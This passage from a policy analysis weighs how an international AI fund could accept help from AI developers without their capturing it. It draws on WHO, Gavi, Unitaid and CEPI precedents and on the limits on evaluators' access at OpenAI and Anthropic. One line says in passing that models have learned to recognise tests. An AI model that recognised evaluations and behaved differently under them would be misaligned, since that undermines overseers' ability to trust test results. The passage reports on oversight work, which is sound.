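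| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Redactions, extra access and approval of Transluce's team | Results on released models, and any requests that OpenAI refused |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then its monitoring | Redactions; access is by agreement | Its findings, within those limits |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Redactions | Lessons from work meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

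OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can insist on removing certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI can't ask Apollo to delete something simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's agreement comes closest to giving OpenAI a veto, because it bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see those results even though the public won't.

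Redactions can still remove most of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be justified, but a regulator in Nairobi who doubted METR's conclusions would have little to check them against.

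Participating developers had also approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. WHO makes a similar concession to medicine makers, but it can also keep a medicine off its list. METR can only publish what it is allowed to and rely on others to act on it.

Critics think OpenAI's terms are too restrictive even for that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that the evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had set up the programme voluntarily,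 but thought it fell well short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Nightingale researchers' warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

These contracts could matter even to countries that never see an evaluator. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI hopes its own programme will help establish best practices for the industry. If an AI fund used these examples to train regulators in a few years, the regulators might learn that a company normally approves its inspectors and edits their reports. This could happen even if developers didn't pay for the training, but their funding would make it less likely that regulators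 were taught an alternative. Transluce already plans to document its working conditions using a competing standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can see what OpenAI did and didn't allow.

### The case for accepting developers' help

Engineers who work for AI developers can show regulators how users get around safeguards, which tests models have learned to recognise, and which failures never appear in a product's documentation. If a fund refused this help to stay independent, the regulators it trained might be able to describe the risks of AI but not find a fault in a real system.

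Some developers have also asked for tighter limits on themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow their most advanced work until safety research and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without giving details. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which is stronger evidence than a statement because they lose time by doing it.

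METR's report on Anthropic also led some people to call for new regulation of AI that helps build better AI, according to NPR. A company trying only to protect itself would probably not have given METR enough access to reach the conclusions that prompted those calls, so developers seem to want outside evaluation for more than show.

A company can still support strict rules for one kind of risk and resist them for another. A slowdown at the frontier might protect both the public and the leading companies' position, the combination Stigler would have looked for. But it wouldn't help a health minister decide who should pay when a chatbot harms a patient. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, also complained that companies had called for governments to act together but "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI.

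In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a commission on AI with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A fund that took no money from developers would therefore not keep their views out of international discussions, though it would avoid giving them another route into those discussions.

### What smaller states and campaigners want

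Governments outside the main AI powers have mostly asked for more independent checking. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland to control the most advanced models. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, makes more detailed requests in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found. They argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols, and report incidents. They also want a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer countries to take part in the UN's discussions.

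Bogantes Zamora and Finlay would build a common safety baseline from existing documents. Most come from governments and standards bodies, but one is a set of promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. This is a practical way to start because companies have already accepted the terms, but it also means a developer's preferences could enter a UN baseline, and then a fund's training courses, without the developer paying anything.

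Language is a more local concern. The Bridgetown summit devoted part of a roundtable to linguistic diversity. A developer may have little commercial reason to test its models carefully in a language with 100,000 speakers. Those speakers' government has good reason to do that testing but may not have the staff.

Campaign groups are more hostile to the companies. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, written with the Global South Alliance for the UN's July meeting in Geneva, says the present system grants "unbridled impunity to powerful corporations". The groups want governments to end that impunity throughout the data and AI supply chain, and to invest in public computing power on a global scale. They also want rich countries to take more of the responsibility, as they do in climate agreements. A fund in which developers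 helped to write the template laws would be hard to reconcile with these demands, whatever the drafts contained.

The interests of developers and recipient countries conflict most directly over liability. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 10 million questions a year, and one answer in a million causes an injury that costs $50,000 to compensate. That makes ten injuries and $500,000 in compensation a year. A developer that had donated $400,000 of computing credits would still save money if the template law made the health ministry pay.

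### Which norms are most exposed?

Test suites and the choice of risks are the most exposed to developer influence. Developers already have many of the best tests and most of the data on how models fail, so a fund would struggle to get equally good material elsewhere. Few officials or journalists would notice if a suite had too few questions in Swahili. A bad choice would also be hard to undo. If 30 regulators had used the same suite for five years, replacing it would mean retraining their staff and losing the ability to compare new models with old ones.

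The rules on what evaluators can publish are nearly as exposed to developer influence, because developers are writing them now and can refuse access to anyone who won't accept them. METR has years of experience and a public reputation, and Anthropic still redacted most of its best evidence. A new regulator in a small country would be much less able to object.

Purchasing terms and incident reporting are somewhat safer. Their details are technical, but nurses and teachers see the failures first-hand, and a ministry can compare contracts from several suppliers. The UN could also organise incident reporting without developers' money. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN concentrate on cross-border problems like this one. Training for regulators could be more or less exposed to developer influence, depending heavily on whether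 company engineers design the whole course or teach a few sessions.

Template laws are the least exposed to developer influence, even though developers could gain a lot from them. In Uganda, years of outside help with drafting did not get a bill on GM crops past a president who wanted strict liability. Template laws are more exposed if they leave the details to technical guidelines. For example, a parliament might make developers liable for the harm their models cause but exempt those whose models had passed approved tests. A developer that had supplied those tests could then limit its liability without changing the law.

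## Which fund rules limit company influence, and what do they cost?

An AI fund would lose very little by denying developers a vote and publishing what they give. It could lose much more by refusing their computing power, because governments might not replace it. There is little evidence on the effect of any single rule, because organisations usually adopt several at once and evaluators have mostly checked whether staff followed the rules, not whether companies lost influence.

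### WHO's rules for company gifts

WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) is the most detailed model. It covers companies, campaign groups, foundations and universities, and it lets WHO treat a non-profit group as a company if companies have enough influence over it. Several of its rules would suit an AI fund:

- WHO can't use company gifts, in cash or in kind, to set standards. That includes gathering information and drafting as well as the final decision.
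- It can't take a financial contribution from a company with a direct commercial interest in the project's outcome, apart from some clinical trials and product development.
- Companies can't pay for so much of a programme that it would need their support to continue.
- A gift gives the company no say in how WHO runs the work, and the company can't use it in advertising.
- WHO doesn't accept staff on loan from companies.

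Under these rules, a bank could help pay for a comparison of medical chatbots, but a developer whose chatbot was in the comparison could not. However, the ban on money from interested companies mentions only "financial contributions". A gift of computing power for something other than standards would face a less strict test, in which the benefit to public health must clearly outweigh the risks. An AI fund that copied this wording would restrict cash more tightly than the gifts most likely to make a country dependent.

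WHO's rules on donated medicines fill part of that gap. The recipient country and WHO must agree in advance how the donation will end, and the donation must not create demand that nobody can meet afterwards. WHO also records the donation's value in its audited accounts. A similar plan for three years of free computing credits would specify who pays in the fourth year and how much. Some countries would have to turn down the credits, however useful, because they could not afford to continue the service afterwards.

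### How well WHO applied them

Governments wanted different things from the framework. Intellectual Property Watch (2016) reported that the European Union stressed WHO's need to work with many kinds of organisation. India said the framework was meant to make such work transparent and manage conflicts of interest, not to encourage or discourage it.

WHO hired outside consultants to review the framework's first three years. They read more than 120 documents and consulted about 150 people and organisations, but only 17.5 per cent of member states answered their survey. According to WHO's summary of the review, the great majority of those consulted thought the framework had at least partly met its immediate aims. The consultants also found that WHO took 18 months to approve a plan for applying the framework, gave the work too little money, and rarely convened the committee meant to review difficult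 proposals. Some people feared that staff had become so cautious that they were missing useful partnerships. It was too early to judge the long-term effects.

The consultants couldn't say what the rules cost, because WHO hadn't kept track. As a rough guess, an AI fund that received 200 offers a year would need about nine full-time staff to check them, if each offer took one person two weeks. At $150,000 each, the staff would cost $1.35 million a year, or about 0.5% of the budget of a fund that spent $1 billion over four years.

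Campaigners objected that the consultants had examined only how WHO applied the framework, not the framework itself. Baby Milk Action's *Evaluation of WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA)* (2019) argues that the framework lets companies gain from WHO's good reputation, and that WHO accepted this partly because governments had underfunded it. The drug industry was happier with the framework, and IFPMA's *WHA 69, 11.3 Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) welcomed a chance "to give an equitable voice" to public and private organisations. Industry support doesn't prove that the framework is weak, since companies also benefit from clear rules.

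Leung and Casswell (2022), in *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes*, examined two online WHO consultations on alcohol policy. Submissions from groups with known links to the alcohol industry rose from 43 in 2019 to 63 in 2020, a quarter of the total. WHO published each group's declared ties to the industry in 2019 but not in 2020, so the researchers had to look the groups up. WHO also published no minutes of an online meeting with alcohol companies. Groups with known tobacco links took part in both consultations, even though WHO refuses to deal with the tobacco industry.

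This evidence shows that WHO neglected its cheapest safeguard, publishing minutes, which costs almost nothing. It doesn't show that companies changed WHO's alcohol plan. Openness also works only if somebody acts on the information. In 2018 WHO's staff proposed meeting the alcohol industry and others every six months, and the alcohol meetings were cut to one a year only after 12 governments objected.

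WHO has also applied the framework to a technology company, Google, when the two worked together on Google Fit, an app that encourages exercise. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the executive board in January 2019 that some people had been afraid of "giving out our brand" in that work, and added that "FENSA is not a fence," Health Policy Watch reported. The app may well have helped people, but a rival could fairly have asked for the same endorsement. An AI fund that put its name on one developer's AI tutor would face the same complaint from other developers.

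### Shutting an industry out

The 2003 tobacco treaty goes much further. Article 5.3 requires its members, now more than 180 countries, to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, to hold those meetings in public where possible, and to refuse partnerships and gifts. Governments can still demand information from the companies without giving them a say in return.

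Health ministries lose little by excluding tobacco companies, which make nothing that a ministry needs. Excluding AI developers would be harder for an AI fund, because they make the product that the fund exists to spread. A complete ban would also be hard to define. WHO's *Framework on engagement with non-State actors* (2018) extends its definition beyond tobacco companies to lobbyists, legal advisers and any body that the companies fund or influence. An AI fund that applied this definition to developers would lose many of the universities and non-profit groups that know the technology best.

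The fund could instead bar developers only from helping to write safety tests or template laws. They could still sell computing to the fund and teach engineers how to use it. To bid, they would have to tell the fund what they know about their models' failures.

### Seats without votes

Gavi lets vaccine makers speak but not vote on board decisions that affect them. This rule works when conflicts are occasional. A vaccine maker might have an interest in 20 of 100 decisions, but an AI developer that sells computing, models and training might have an interest in 80. The rule would bar the developer from most votes, so it would be simpler to give it no vote at all.

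Adding members with other interests to the committee doesn't solve the problem. G2H2, a network of health campaigners, quotes legal experts at a 2015 WHO meeting who concluded that a mixed committee may represent more groups, but one member's conflict of interest "does not balance out the conflict of interest of another". For example, a hospital chain and a developer might disagree about prices but both want the fund to buy more software.

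Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that technology companies need to take part in the discussions because they control most of the advanced systems. They also warn that small states may find themselves negotiating with firms whose technical advantages become political influence. WHO's rules for hearings address both concerns reasonably well. Companies present evidence and answer questions but don't join the debate, and WHO publishes their positions wherever possible. The main drawback is that a committee may think of a question after the company has left, though it can send the question in writing.

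### Cash and caps

A rule that developers may give only untied cash would let the fund choose its own suppliers, but it would probably also shrink the gifts. Suppose a developer offers credits with a list price of $100 million that cost it $30 million to provide. If the fund insists on cash, the developer might give $30 million. With a 40 per cent discount for buying in bulk, the fund could then buy computing with a list price of $50 million, half as much as the credits offered, from any supplier. It could also spend the money on something else, such as nurses' training.

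A cap limits how much a fund relies on any one company, but the fund has to decide whether to apply the cap to its total budget or to each programme. A developer that gives $50 million to a $1 billion fund supplies 5 per cent of its money. If the whole gift goes to a $60 million schools programme, the developer supplies 83 per cent of that programme's money. WHO's rule avoids this problem by applying to each activity separately, but it sets no percentage and leaves staff to judge what counts as dependence.

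A percentage cap also reduces how much developers can give when governments cut their contributions, which is when the fund most needs money. If the cap for all developers together is 10 per cent of the fund, they can give $100 million when governments give $900 million, but only $60 million if governments cut their contributions to $540 million. The committee would then be under pressure to waive the cap, so the fund's charter should specify who can do that and for how long.

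### Computing that a country can leave

The Global Fund paid about 30 per cent less for malaria drugs when it made suppliers bid against each other, and an AI fund could buy computing the same way. The contract could require the winner to return a ministry's data in a common format, hand over any model adapted to a local language, and keep the service running while the ministry moves to another supplier. If these terms halved the ministry's $4 million switching cost in the earlier example, the supplier's maximum price would fall from $8 million to $7 million a year. The ministry could save up to $2 million over two years, so terms that added $500,000 to the contract would be good value. The fund would need engineers who could judge the bids, and it would have to wait some months for a service that a donor might provide within a week.

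Shared regional pools of processors could make such terms easier to get. Camelli and de Mooij report that more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub. They propose linking regional centres and shared computing to multilingual data sets, funded by a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. Ten countries sharing a pool could afford two suppliers and enough engineers to move work between the suppliers, which few of the ten could do alone.

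Xinhua reported that the Bridgetown proposal for such pools included contributions from businesses. The form of those contributions affects how much influence a donor has. If a developer gave credits on its own cloud to a pool serving ten countries, it could cut off all ten at once. Donating processors would remove that risk, but the pool would have to replace them as they aged. Replacing $100 million worth of processors every five years would cost about $20 million a year, and a pool without a budget for that would soon be asking the same donor for more.

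### Paying for independent tests

A separate standard-setter for AI would write the safety tests, take no money from developers and be able to fail a model without hurting its own programme. The nearest precedent is WHO's ban on company gifts for standard-setting, which has been awkward to apply. WHO (2019) told its board that it had struggled to define how far outside groups could contribute to this work, because it needed their data but had to guard against undue influence. An AI standard-setter would need developers' data even more than WHO needs data from outside groups.

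The AI tester would also need steady public money. WHO's prequalification programme cost about $40 million a year when WHO introduced its broader fees. An AI tester with the same annual cost would take 16 per cent of a fund's budget if the fund spent $1 billion over four years, but about 5 per cent if it spent $3 billion. The smaller fund would do better to share the tester with other funds or with national regulators. Developers could pay a standard fee for each test, as manufacturers do at WHO, if they paid before the result and the tester could keep operating if any one of them stopped paying.

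### A levy in place of gifts

Unitaid gets much of its money from a tax on air tickets. In July 2006 France began charging passengers from one euro for an economy ticket within Europe to 40 euros for a long-haul business-class ticket. Airlines collect the money with the fare and pass it to the state. Several other countries, including Chile and South Korea, introduced similar charges. An airline that dislikes one of Unitaid's grants can't withhold the payment, and its rivals on the same route pay the same amount.

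The voluntary contribution that the United Nations proposes for technology platforms would lack this protection. A compulsory charge could raise enough. If five countries each charged 0.1 per cent on $50 billion a year of cloud and AI sales, they would raise $250 million a year, or $1 billion over four years. Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

A levy makes the fund depend on governments instead of companies. France, for example, has supplied most of Unitaid's levy money. A levy is also politically difficult. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies just before the first payments were due, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy that fell mainly on American developers could provoke the same response. And because a levy raises only money, the fund would still have to hire or contract the engineers that a developer might have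 lent.

### When a fund rewrites its terms

A rule limits company influence only if the fund can keep it in place. Governments and foundations launched CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases, in 2017. Its first access policy set out in detail what companies would owe in return for its money, including on prices and on the use of their technology if they abandoned a project. Large vaccine makers objected, and in December 2018 the board replaced the policy with a much shorter statement of principles.

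Médecins Sans Frontières called the change a step backwards because the new policy no longer committed companies to specific terms that would keep vaccines affordable. CEPI replied that the old policy had been too rigid. CEPI needed companies that had other uses for their factories and scientists, and the same terms couldn't suit both a small biotechnology firm and a multinational. It said it would include access terms in each contract.

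Both accounts could be right. A contract can bind a company more tightly than a general policy does, but outsiders can't tell whether it does without reading the contract. CEPI later published summaries of the access terms in its Covid-19 vaccine contracts, which answered part of the criticism. An AI fund could require a few terms in every contract, such as the return of data and a year's notice before a service ends, and negotiate the rest. It would lose any developer that refused the required terms, so it should find out which developers would refuse before promising anyone their services.

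### Three ways to raise $1 billion

The comparison below uses invented funds and assumes that each could replace 90 per cent of a cash gift in time to keep its programmes running, but only 10 per cent of donated computing. The leverage figures use the formula given earlier.

| | No developer money | 10% untied cash, no vote | 40% computing power, with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and foundations | $1 billion | $900 million | $600 million |
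| Developers | Nothing | $100 million | $400 million of credits at list price |
| Money the fund can spend on anything | $1 billion | $1 billion | $600 million |
| Developers' leverage | None from gifts | $10 million | $360 million |
| Main gain | Free choice of suppliers and tests | Extra money with few ties | Computing and engineers at once |
| Main risk | Governments don't pay | Staff avoid offending a donor | Dependence, and a say over its remedies |

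Suppose recipient countries want to spend $300 million on computing and $700 million on training, data and regulators. The first two funds can do that. The third has $100 million more in computing than they want and $100 million less for everything else. Its developers could also vote against giving countries money to switch suppliers.

The comparison changes if governments and foundations will give only $600 million whatever the rules are. The first fund then has $600 million and the second has about $667 million. The third still has $600 million plus the credits, which would be worth $240 million if a large buyer could get 40 per cent off the list price. The first fund would have to spend $240 million to match that computing, leaving $360 million for other work. That is a high price for independence, and a minister whose country has no computing capacity might reasonably refuse to pay it.

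Even then, the fund doesn't need to give developers a vote. It could accept computing credits from several developers, agree with each country on how the credits will end, and pay for safety tests out of the $600 million. If a developer would withdraw $400 million of computing rather than give up one committee vote, that would show how much it expected the vote to be worth.

Even the first fund would buy computing from developers and might depend on their advice about what to buy, so it needs tenders and exit terms as much as the others do.

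### What the UN's safeguards leave open

The United Nations plan includes annual public reports, independent evaluations during the work, and open data, in addition to the published decisions, independent panels and time limit described earlier. The evaluations could catch a shift in grants early if evaluators can see each grant and not only the total spending.

Measured against the rules that WHO, Gavi and others have tried, the plan leaves a good deal unspecified:

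- whether developers can vote on the steering committee, and when a member must withdraw from a decision
- whether their gifts can pay for safety tests, template laws or the training of regulators
- how much any one company can supply, to the whole fund or to one country
- who decides what donated computing is worth
- who pays when the credits run out, and how a country gets its data and adapted models back
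- whether the fund's rules also apply to the separate mechanism that would match companies' gifts with countries.

Closing the other gaps could achieve little if the last one stays open, because a developer that disliked the fund's rules could offer the same credits through the matching mechanism. The UN asks for "transparency safeguards" on gifts from cryptocurrency exchanges and for measures to reduce the risks of debt swaps, but its conditions for donated computing include nothing about conflicts of interest.

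Fund rules can also take too long to apply. The UN suggests a fund that pays out rapidly, but WHO needed 18 months just to approve a plan for applying its rules. If an AI fund were that slow to apply its own, ministries could build their services on donated computing before anyone checked the terms. A time limit on the fund wouldn't help them, because their contracts with the developer could outlast it.

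### Would strict rules push companies into private deals?

Some supporters of company money would argue that a strict fund protects nobody, because developers will go directly to ministries and offer terms that no committee has seen. The argument depends on whether stricter rules push gifts into private deals. Suppose a fund with moderate rules attracts $400 million of computing, all with an agreed plan for how the support will end. If stricter rules cut that to $100 million and the other $300 million goes into private deals without such a plan, countries have less protection overall. If developers would have made those private deals anyway, the stricter fund has lost some gifts but hasn't caused the deals.

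The tobacco industry's experience partly supports the objection. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which health agencies wouldn't work with, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Exclusion didn't stop the company from funding health research, but it did deny that funding the approval of WHO, which refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. CEPI's experience also shows that companies can weaken a fund's terms by threatening to stay away.

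Other evidence suggests that such rules don't deter companies. In its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026), NCD Alliance complains about a growing number of proposals for WHO to work with companies, almost ten years after WHO adopted its framework. Gavi's *Evaluation Management Response* (2021) records that its work with companies from 2016 to 2020 met its targets for extra money and expertise, when vaccine makers couldn't vote on their own contracts. Neither case is conclusive, because nobody knows how many companies would have approached WHO under looser rules, and Gavi was a very large customer, which may have given vaccine makers a reason to accept its rules.

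Developers already make deals directly with governments, including those of Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates, even though no AI fund exists whose rules they might want to avoid. Strict fund rules therefore can't be the main cause of such deals, but they could lead to more of them. The risk is greatest for computing power, which a developer can offer to a ministry as easily as to a fund. It is smaller for untied cash, because a company that gives cash to a fund may mainly want good publicity, and it would get less of that from a private deal with one ministry.

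A fund could also protect countries that accept private offers. It could publish a model contract, lend a ministry an engineer and a lawyer to review the developer's draft, and help pay for a later move to another supplier. Spending $200,000 on advice for each of 50 deals would cost $10 million, or one per cent of a $1 billion fund. A ministry could still ignore the advice and sign, and probably would if it had no other offer.
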